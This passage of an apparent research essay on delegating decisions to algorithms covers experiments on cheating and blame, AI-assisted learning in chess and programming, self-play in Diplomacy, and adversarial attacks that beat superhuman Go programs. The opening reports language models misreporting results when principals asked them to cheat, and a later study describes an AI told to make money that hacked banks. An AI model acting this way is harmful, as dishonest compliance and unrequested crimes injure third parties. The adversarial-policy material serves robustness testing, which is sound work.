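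General reminders about honesty reduced the cheating, but an explicit ban on misreporting in the specific task, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced it most. Somebody has to foresee the particular kind of cheating to write such a ban, which is again the problem of incomplete contracts. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

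An algorithm may need to pursue its principal's aims for delegation to be reasonable, but that isn't enough when the decision affects other people. In these results, the models that cheated on request did what their principals wanted, while most of the human agents did not. A dishonest principal is therefore better off delegating to the machine, but the lie harms others.

### Whether the machine takes the blame

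People may delegate a decision partly to avoid blame for it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people avoid more blame by delegating to a machine than to a person. Their 149 participants solved ten puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine somebody else's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that made errors at the same rate. The person affected could raise or reduce the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

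People gave an average of €0.85 to someone whose own answer had failed them and €1.30 to someone who had relied on an algorithm that failed. When the agent was a human instead of an algorithm, they gave €0.73 to someone whose own answer had failed and €0.83 to someone who had relied on the agent. Only the difference for the algorithm is statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

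However, they tested the two differences separately. The difference was about 35 cents larger for the algorithm than for the human agent, and based on their published figures, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Participants delegated to the algorithm only slightly more often than to a person (56% against 46%), which could also be chance.

People may also delegate to feel less guilty. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave away significantly less. They may have already decided to keep more before choosing ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman also compared ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that did the same job, which helps separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility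 from the effect of using a computer.

Other experiments found little or no such effect. Feier and colleagues cite a study by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people felt about equally responsible and guilty whether they shared a decision with a machine or with another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers placed very slightly more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI adviser when someone followed selfish advice, but they did not punish people less for having followed a human's advice.

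Part of the disagreement may come from whether the machine only gave advice or acted itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which one party told another to make money, and the other chose to do it by hacking banks. Participants blamed the hacker more than the party that gave the instruction, whether the hacker was a person or an AI.

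If this also holds outside experiments, a dishonest principal has two reasons to set vague goals. She doesn't have to ask for the wrongdoing, and she may get less of the blame. Feier and colleagues suggest that the law may need to hold companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for the harm their artificial agents cause. Such liability would also give an honest firm a reason to state what its pricing program must not do.

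### How well a human agent would do

Defenders of delegation can reply that human agents also misunderstand their instructions and cheat. Economists developed the theory of incomplete contracts to deal with human agents, who have interests of their own. If a program doesn't quite pursue the firm's aims, that alone is not enough reason to reject it, because the manager may not quite pursue them either.

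In the earlier pricing example, the manager earned 50 per decision and the program earned 70 when it worked. Leaving aside failures and checking costs, if the program's prices drive away customers worth 25 per decision, it contributes only 45 and the firm should keep the manager. But if she gives away discounts to reach a sales bonus, at a cost of 8 per decision, she contributes only 42 and the program is the better choice. The firm has to estimate both losses, and it may overlook the manager's discounts because it is used to them.

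The experiments support this reply only in some situations. In the die-rolling task, both human and machine agents overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to be honest, so an honest principal had little reason to prefer one to the other. When Köbis and colleagues let principals select an agent by its past reports, the principals preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, although they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In the common-fund game, the alternative to delegating was playing for oneself, and people who played for themselves reached the target at least as often as those who delegated.

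Comparing average results can also miss how mistakes spread. Ten managers who misunderstand the firm's aims will probably do so in different ways, and some may notice that customers are unhappy. A single program applies the same misunderstanding to every product, but if somebody notices, the firm can correct it everywhere at once.

The firm can make the comparison fairer by letting the program price one group of products and the manager price a similar group. It should then count returning customers and complaints as well as profit, and run the comparison long enough for customers who feel overcharged to leave.

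## Whether practising with an algorithm builds skill or replaces it

Working with a pricing program can make a manager better or worse at pricing, so a firm that compares the two this year may get a different result in five years. Professional Go players improved after strong programs became available, but nobody recorded how they practised. Other studies have observed or controlled how people use an algorithm while they learn, and they suggest that the same program can help one person learn and hinder another.

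*Substitute use* of an algorithm replaces a person's own practice, as when the club chess player looks up the engine's move instead of working one out. *Complement use* supports that practice, as when she chooses a move herself and then uses the engine to find out why it fails.

Comparing people with and without an algorithm can hide the effects of how they use it. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, ran two laboratory experiments on learning to program and found that access to a language model had no significant effect on how much students learned overall. Students who had the model do some of the learning for them, such as solving exercises, covered more topics but understood each one less well. Those who asked it for explanations understood the topics better but covered no more of them. These effects can cancel out in a total score. For example, a student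 who covers 15 topics and understands 40% of each may score the same as one who covers 10 and understands 60%. The comparison between kinds of use was exploratory, and because the students chose how to use the model, it may partly reflect differences between them.

### When the machine is only the opponent

A chess computer that plays only the opposing side can't replace the learner's practice, because she has to find all her own moves. Gaessler and Piezunka, in *Training with AI*, studied what happened when such machines first went on sale. The Chess Challenger reached Western shops in 1977, and by 1981 worldwide sales of chess computers were about 1.4 million. Players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989, because no Soviet manufacturer made a competitive machine and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out.

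If chess computers helped people learn, Western players should have pulled ahead of Soviet players after 1977 and lost that advantage after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka compared the yearly ratings of 19,285 tournament players between 1970 and 2000, adjusting for age, each player's usual level and trends that affected everyone. The ratings followed the expected pattern. Access to chess computers gave players a one-time gain of about 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.516.

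Gaessler and Piezunka know where players lived but not who owned a chess computer, so their estimate covers owners and non-owners together. The players who trained with a computer probably gained more than that estimate. In a 1987 survey, about a sixth of West German chess players had one. If the same share of tournament players did, and only owners benefited, the owners gained about 65 points. The true figure is likely lower, because tournament players were probably more likely to own one than the average player.

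Only players weaker than the best computer on sale improved. Early computers played like amateurs at best and were little help to masters, but as they got better, stronger players benefited too. Players in countries with few tournaments, who presumably had fewer people to practise with, also gained more. Players with access to a computer entered fewer tournaments. Computers seem to have replaced human training partners, while players still did their own practising.

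The return to equal ratings after 1989 is not very strong evidence by itself, because the collapse of the Soviet system changed much else in its players' lives. Stronger evidence is that the gains went to players below the machines' level, since that comparison holds among people in the same region and year. The moves provide weaker support. Gaessler and Piezunka used Stockfish to grade 21 million of them, and the overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Play with the white pieces did improve measurably, which fits the explanation because early computers always opened the same way as White, so people usually took White themselves. But the difference between the two colours could also be due to chance.

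Practising against a machine also taught players less about exploiting blunders, which people sometimes make when they are tired or distracted but chess computers rarely make. In games between Western and Soviet players, Gaessler and Piezunka counted the worst tenth of moves as blunders. An opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning by about 32 percentage points if the player had no access to chess computers, and by about 30 points if the player did.

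Players with access were still more likely to win in both kinds of game, by about 8 percentage points when the opponent made no blunder and about 5 when the opponent made one. So the machines had improved their ability to punish mistakes less than their play in general. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since an opponent's blunder adds less to the chances of a player who was already likely to win. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might teach more if it occasionally made human mistakes.

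### Help before the move and help after it

A modern engine can also find moves for the learner. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week experiment to see what happens when students can ask for this help. More than 200 chess club members continued their usual coaching and practised on the same app against an engine that adapted to their level.

According to the study's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted all students when a position contained an especially good move, without telling them what it was. After a student moved, the app either confirmed that she had found it or showed her what she had missed and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move before they played.

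Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. If both groups started at the same level, those with the button finished about a fifth behind. The gap remained in tests several weeks later, according to an interview with Hamsa Bastani in Knowledge at Wharton.

Both groups had AI help, so the experiment compares two designs for an AI trainer and can't show whether either is better than practising without AI. The 64% also includes whatever the students learned from their coaches.

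*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in high-school mathematics that did include students without AI. Compared with them, students who practised with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in an exam taken without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades were no lower than those of the students without AI. Giving learners the solution can therefore be worse than giving them no AI.

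The chess students with the button learned less partly because they practised less. Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that they completed 24% fewer training games, and that many felt less of a sense of accomplishment when they used the button. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%, less than half of the difference between the groups. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game.

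Poulidis found that using the button to reveal the move did harm when a position was difficult for a student but within her ability, and made little difference when it was trivial or far too hard. This finding is less secure than the comparison between the two groups, because the students decided when to press the button. It is still plausible, because a student has little to learn from a move she would have found at once and may not understand one that is far beyond her.

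Students asked for about 5 moves a game in the first week and 11 in the last. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." The increase resembles the feedback loop in Huang and Vishnoi's model. But learners in that model delegate more because the algorithm gets better results, while these students were giving in to temptation. The button did improve their play in training games at first, as delegation can in the model.

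Stronger players overused the button just as beginners did. The button did less harm to the learning of students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than they would have without it.

Weaker players gained most from chess computers, but in other studies people with more knowledge or experience benefited more. Lehmann and colleagues found that language models helped students who knew more about programming and harmed those who knew less. Yao reports that in a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers who had worked with AI later did better without it than senior lawyers who hadn't used it, while junior lawyers showed no average gain.

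One possible explanation is that beginners learn from playing an opponent even if they don't know how to study its play, because they have to respond to each move. When a program supplies solutions, people learn only if they can judge those solutions or ask good questions. The chess students' experience suggests that even people who can do this may not bother when they can get the answer with one click.

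### Whether delay or a price protects learning

If easy answers are the problem, a trainer could deduct points for them. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with 124 adults who solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone took a test without AI at the start and another at the end. For 20 minutes in between, one group kept solving puzzles alone, while two other groups could ask the AI where one of the objects belonged. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

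Between the two tests, the number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. We would expect this order if help replaced practice, but people varied too much for the experiment to establish that it did. Even the largest difference, between cheap help and no AI, is one that chance alone would match or exceed, in either direction, about one time in five. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, which made any effect harder to detect.

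People who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more, whereas the number of requests did not predict improvement once Wu and colleagues had accounted for initial ability. People chose when to ask, so those who waited longer may simply have been more determined to learn. A future experiment could test this by making some people wait before the help button works, which Hamsa Bastani suggests as a design for AI tutors.

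Getting answers from an AI may also make people less willing to persist without one. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a version of GPT-5 that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone from the start.

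This comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues excluded anybody who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass that threshold by copying its answers, so weak participants could remain in the AI group when they would have been excluded from the other.

A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). People who had had AI still skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this could easily be chance. The evidence that a short period with AI lowers performance straight afterwards is thus better than the evidence that it makes people give up. The results also varied with what people said they had used the AI for:

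| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, and those who asked for answers did worse. But people who ignored the AI solved far more problems than people who never had it. The AI is unlikely to have taught fractions to people who didn't use it, so the groups probably differed in ways the earlier test didn't detect. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

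Most participants probably already knew how to work with fractions, the session lasted about 15 minutes, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The experiments show how people behave just after they lose access to an AI, which may have little to do with what they would have learned over a year.

### When a later test excludes the machine

The people in the fractions experiments had no warning that they would have to finish without the algorithm's help, whereas tournament chess players know in advance that they will play unaided and can practise for it.

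Yao looked for a similar difference among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, between 2018 and 2025. People can use AI freely in practice there, and the site can't enforce its 2024 ban on AI in contests. Yao linked some of the users to the rosters of two competitions that do exclude AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for individuals. Contestants must qualify for the finals, which are supervised.

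Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits an AI's code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Someone who has become more careful might show the same pattern.

Among 5,283 users not on the rosters, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved less. Users one standard deviation higher on this pattern gained 18 fewer rating points on average, or about 6% of the average gain. The relationship was nearly twice as strong among those who started competing after the first widely used AI coding assistant appeared in June 2021. Among 1,407 users on the rosters, Yao found no clear relationship.

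The university contest results point the other way. Among contestants who had started competing after June 2021, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. Each standard deviation of shift went with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. The sample was 67 people, and if there were no real relationship, one at least this strong would still appear by chance between 5% and 6% of the time.

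Yao concludes that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude people who let it replace their practice. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The difference between users on and off the rosters is only just statistically significant, and it depends on whom Yao counts as active. When he includes less active users, AI-like practice is associated with smaller gains for people on the rosters too. People on the rosters also tend to have coaches and teammates, who may keep them practising properly. The shift towards AI-like practice didn't begin when the main AI tools came out, so part of it may have other causes.

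If Yao is right that the two groups use AI differently, it may be because the contests select people who would have practised well anyway, or because the prospect of competing without AI leads people to practise better. Yao can't separate these explanations, and professional chess and Go players fit both.

If expecting a test changes how people practise, the pricing manager's firm could help protect her skill, as well as measure it, by regularly testing her with the program switched off and telling her about the tests in advance. Otherwise the tests would only measure her skill.

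### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Players who were better than the early chess computers had nothing to learn from them. AlphaZero is stronger than any human, so even a world champion could learn from it if people can understand the concepts it has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of these concepts and teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

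AlphaZero's network converts a chess position into a long list of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted combination of those numbers. To find one, they solved

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to the constraints that define the concept}$$

where $v$ is the list of weights and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs. Minimising that sum pushes most of the weights to zero and leaves a simple combination. The constraints can describe a single position or a sequence of moves, so the method can also find ideas that take several moves to carry out.

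Many of the concepts found in this way could be familiar or useless. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI program could learn and use it. They then gave the grandmasters puzzles made from positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

In one of these positions, most players would capture with a rook and keep playing on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to regroup its pieces on the queen's side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After seeing AlphaZero's moves in positions like this, all four grandmasters found more of its moves than before.

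So the grandmasters could learn from the program. But they learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in selected positions, which does not show that they would win more games. Four people are also too few to show how widely the method would work. The method produces positions without explanations in words, so Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters to work out the idea behind each example. A club player might remember the queen move and miss the reason for it. A pricing manager would also have no instructive examples to study, because nobody has prepared any from her program.

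### A study of the long-run effect

The experiments described here lasted between 15 minutes and about three months. The chess-computer data cover three decades and Yao's data cover eight years, but neither dataset shows who used a machine or how they used it. No study has randomly assigned people to different ways of practising and followed them for years.

Such a study could assign chess beginners to practise without an algorithm, against one, with one that comments after each move, or with one that shows its best move whenever they ask. Comparing the other groups with the one that had no algorithm would show whether having one helped or hurt, which the 12-week experiment could not do. Half the players in each group would know from the start that they would be tested every year without help, and the other half would take a single unannounced test at the end. If the players who expected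 tests did better on the final one, this would suggest that expecting a test improves practice, though the researchers would have to allow for what people learn by taking the earlier tests.

The tests would need to grade people's moves rather than rely on their ratings, which can stay the same when everybody improves. They should also include opponents who make human mistakes, since players who trained with chess computers were worse at exploiting such mistakes. The researchers would have to keep testing people who stopped practising, because an algorithm that makes practice dull may do much of its harm by making people quit.

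The study would need about 2,200 beginners to compare four ways of practising. In the second fractions experiment, the difference in correct answers was about a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers need about 390 people in each group, or 560 if they expect to lose 30% of them.

A large chess site could recruit enough participants, and chess engines already play so far above beginners' level that further improvements would hardly affect the results. Hamsa Bastani's team chose chess partly because language models keep changing while researchers study them. A study of trainee pricing managers would have the same problem. It would also need several firms to take part and agree on the same tests, since few firms train hundreds of people to set prices.

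## Whether strength in a game carries over to real strategic situations

AlphaZero's methods rely on conditions that hold in chess but not in most real situations, so they may not produce an equally strong pricing program or negotiator.

### What chess gives a learner

Igami notes that chess, shogi and Go are all games in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, and their payoffs sum to zero. The rules determine which moves are legal and exactly what position each move leads to. A program can therefore simulate any line of play to the end, establish for certain who won, and repeat this millions of times.

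An online shop has none of these advantages. It doesn't know in advance how customers will respond to a price. A good month may be due to the price, the weather or a rival running out of stock, and the shop can't replay the month at another price to find out. It also competes for customers with several rivals, though all the shops would gain if they all charged more.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) surveys models in which rival firms also change the market by entering, leaving and investing, so a decision made today can affect competition for years. These models typically have more than one equilibrium and often have too many states to solve exactly.

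### What self-play can guarantee

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses at random, playing each option a third of the time. A player who does this wins as often as she loses on average, whatever her opponent does, even if the opponent knows her strategy.

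The same holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game. If the game favours neither side, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy, given enough computing power and memory. This is why a program that has never seen a human game can still be safe to use against human players.

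The guarantee is only against losing. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, but would lose every round to a player who noticed. The guarantee also applies only to an exact equilibrium, and programs for games as large as Go can only approximate one.

In a general-sum game, self-play may settle on an equilibrium that people don't use. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise, so both conventions are equilibria. An agent that trains against copies of itself may drift towards the left by chance, and training then reinforces the habit until it always keeps left. It always scores 1 against its copies, but 0 against people who keep right.

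More self-play wouldn't help, because the agent already has the highest possible score against its copies. It could learn the human convention by watching a few human drivers, but self-play includes none. Language is a larger example of the same problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### Diplomacy without human data

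The board game Diplomacy tests this on a much larger scale. Seven players, each playing a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit only if the supporting order exactly matches the move it supports. Players therefore need allies, although only one of them can win. The seven scores add up to a fixed total, but two players can still gain together at the others' expense, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply.

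In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on the "no-press" form of Diplomacy, in which players can't talk to each other. In a two-player version, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against leading human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, equally good players would average 14.3%. DORA and SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games, each scored below that when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0%, and SearchBot scored only 1.1%.

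The researchers then trained DORA again from a different random start. One copy of either version playing against six copies of the other scored only 3% to 8%. The two versions had learned by the same method, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why both did badly. They had probably settled on different conventions. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of a weaker agent based on human games, so enough extra skill can make up for unfamiliar conventions.

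A later tournament tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six of the 62 human players. The rankings include only the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but less close | 26% | 3 |
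| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

DORA was about average, which is a poor result for an agent that had clearly beaten leading players in the two-player version. The scores have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or that the tournament alone shows a difference in strength between it and BRBot. But the gap between DORA and the two Diplodocus agents is large enough to be convincing.

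### Keeping self-play close to human play

Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but its training penalised moves that people would be unlikely to make. A network first learned from recorded games how probable each move is for a human player. These probabilities are written $\tau$. Each simulated player then chose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

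where $u(\pi)$ is the expected reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing. In the best policy, the probability of a move $a$ is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the move's expected reward.

On the narrow road, suppose people keep right 90% of the time but the agent and its copies have settled on the left. Keeping left now earns 1 and keeping right earns 0. With $\lambda = 1$, right has a weight of 0.9 and left has $0.1 \times e$, or 0.27, so the agent switches to the right 77% of the time. Its copies do the same, which makes keeping right the better choice, and after a few more rounds they all keep right about 96% of the time.

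With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight for left is about 2,200 and the agents stay where they are. So a weak penalty can't make agents abandon a convention they have already adopted, although it can be enough if they start from human habits.

Diplodocus models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, and it uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves. This lets it predict people fairly well without copying their mistakes. Ordinary self-play that started from human play worked less well, because the agent's moves drifted away from human ones as training went on.

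### Winning at Diplomacy and persuading people

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Cicero uses the board and what the players have said to predict what each of them will do, then chooses its own orders and the actions it will try to get its partners to take. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games turns this plan into messages, and filters remove those that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

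Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, who weren't told that a particular game included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people. These results show that it could win against people, but not that it negotiated well, because an agent can win by choosing good orders even if it negotiates badly.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two skills. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other places. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. For each of the seven powers, it also ended with more supply centres on average than the people who played that power.

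To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before the talking began. They counted a player as persuaded if she then followed a suggestion that hadn't been part of her plan. Cicero's suggestions persuaded people 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people.

Distrust may explain some of this difference. The players knew they were facing an AI and became fairly good at recognising it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people, although Cicero seems to have broken its promises less often than people did. The comparison of broken promises is rough, because about half of those the detection method flagged were false positives. A firm whose suppliers know they are negotiating with a program might face the same distrust, even if the program is honest.

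Sending messages also helped Cicero little when it played against copies of itself. In 180 games, three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These results suggest that Cicero wins mainly through its choice of orders, so its record is weak evidence that a similar agent could negotiate a contract.

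Cicero also evaluates messages only by their effect on the current turn's orders, not on relationships later in the game. This omission would matter more in business, where a supplier may remember for years how a firm treated it.

*DipLLM* (2025) describes a newer agent, a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy that breaks each turn's orders into a sequence of smaller choices. It outperformed several other programs, including Cicero. These results show progress in choosing orders, but the agent may be no better at persuading people.

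### Games with hidden information

Chess also differs from business in that both players can see the whole board. A firm usually doesn't know its rivals' costs, and a negotiator doesn't know the other side's lowest acceptable offer. Recent programs suggest that hidden information alone doesn't necessarily prevent strong play.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play a real-time war game in which players can't see the whole map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat one of the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

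The Generals.io agent learned from wins and losses alone, but it had a simulator that can produce over 40 million frames per second on one processor. One-on-one Generals.io is still a zero-sum game with known rules.

Even multimillion-dollar industrial efforts had failed to master Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego agent that combines self-play with search during the game. Its developers also applied their techniques to the Chinese card game dou dizhu and to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. But an agent's high score in Hanabi with copies of itself wouldn't show that it can cooperate with people, since earlier agents trained by plain self-play did poorly with human partners.

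Strength in a game can also come largely from search. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. The program, Obscuro, learned nothing by playing this game. It searches during play and uses Stockfish's evaluation of ordinary chess positions, which works because the two games are similar, whereas a pricing program has no comparable evaluation to use.

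### How superhuman Go programs lose

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a program that beats every human may be far from unbeatable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to defeat KataGo, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

The opponents that scored 97% against KataGo don't play Go well, but win by leading it into serious blunders. The Elo formula would still put them about 600 points ahead of KataGo, because it is based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong player is strong in general. The same method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn it and beat these programs consistently without a computer's help.

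An exact equilibrium strategy could not lose like this, so KataGo must be far from one in some positions. This may be because it seldom reached those positions during self-play and so trained little on them. DORA had a similar problem in two-player Diplomacy. It beat leading humans, but an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play.

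Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including more training on vulnerable positions and a different type of network. The defended programs remained very strong in ordinary games, though the one with the new network used about a thousand times as much search to reach a similar rating. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program.

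A high rating is therefore weak evidence of how well a program will do against someone who has studied it. This matters less to a club player who analyses her games with an engine, since nobody is trying to trick the engine. But a firm's rivals and customers can make money by finding prices that its program handles badly, and once one of them has a method, others may be able to copy it.

### Training on an inaccurate model of the market

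Researchers who work on games have an exact simulator, an advantage Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence". Economists usually have only records of people's choices, which may omit the reasons for those choices.

Suppose the shop's rival charges 40, so the shop sells $140 - 2p$ units on an ordinary day. In the past, the manager charged 30 on ordinary days and sold 80 units. On holidays, when demand was 20 units higher, she charged 40 and also sold 80. If the firm builds a simulator from these records without marking which days were holidays, the simulator will predict that price has no effect on sales.

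An agent trained in that simulator will raise the price as far as it can. At a price of 60, the simulator predicts sales of 80 units and revenue of 4,800 a day. On an ordinary day, the shop would actually sell 20 units and take in 1,200, half of the 2,400 it took in under the manager. A more capable agent would still make this error, because it would be better at finding the prices at which the simulator overestimates revenue most.

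The firm could correct the simulator by setting some prices at random, but that takes time. If daily sales vary by about 20 units for other reasons, the firm needs about 63 days at each of two prices to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 units. A large firm can test many products at once, although customers may switch between those products and make the results harder to interpret.

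The market may change before the firm has enough data. The rules of chess stay the same when a stronger player sits down, but a rival may cut its price when the new program starts to win the rival's customers. The firm can't reliably predict from past records how rivals will respond to a way of pricing they have never faced.

In Rawat's own simulations, dynamic programming, an older method, generally matched or outperformed reinforcement learning when the problem was small enough to solve exactly. A shop with a few products and a good model of demand may therefore not need a learned agent.

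### Tests for a new setting

Before a firm trusts an agent that must cooperate with others, it can train the agent several times from different random starts and pair the resulting versions with each other. This test costs little and would have exposed DORA's problem without human players. Passing it isn't sufficient, because all the versions may share a convention that people don't use. The firm should then test the agent with people who played no part in its training. If the firm's customers or suppliers will know that the agent is a program, the people in the test should know too.

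The firm should also pay attackers to try to beat the agent. They should include both a trained program and experienced people, and they need unlimited practice against a fixed copy of the agent, as KataGo's opponents had. After each repair, a new attacker should start from scratch, since a method similar to the blocked one may still work. The firm should look at the agent's worst result as well as its average, because rivals will repeat whatever works.

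The best test of a simulator is a prediction made in advance. The shop can choose some products and prices at random, write down the sales the simulator predicts, and then charge those prices. In the example, an ordinary day at a price of 40 would bring about 60 sales instead of the predicted 80. Ordinary variation could hide an error of that size on one day, but probably not over several weeks.

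If the agent passes, the firm can let it price a small share of its products, with a limit on how far it may move each price. The trial has to last long enough for rivals to notice and respond, and the firm should repeat it when a new competitor enters or customers' habits change.

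## What changes when the other side delegates too

Rivals may respond to a firm's pricing program by delegating to one of their own. Each program then reacts to the other, so a firm can influence its rival's behaviour through the instructions it gives its program. The firm can even profit from giving the program a goal that differs from the firm's own. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they worked out the theory for human agents long before firms had learned algorithms to delegate to.

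### Why an agent with fixed instructions can get more

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer may say that she won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe her. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes an arrangement that makes such a limit credible. If the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale.

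This works only if the seller knows about the limit and the agent can't exceed it. It is risky, because the seller may also have committed to accepting no less than $19,000, and then there is no sale.

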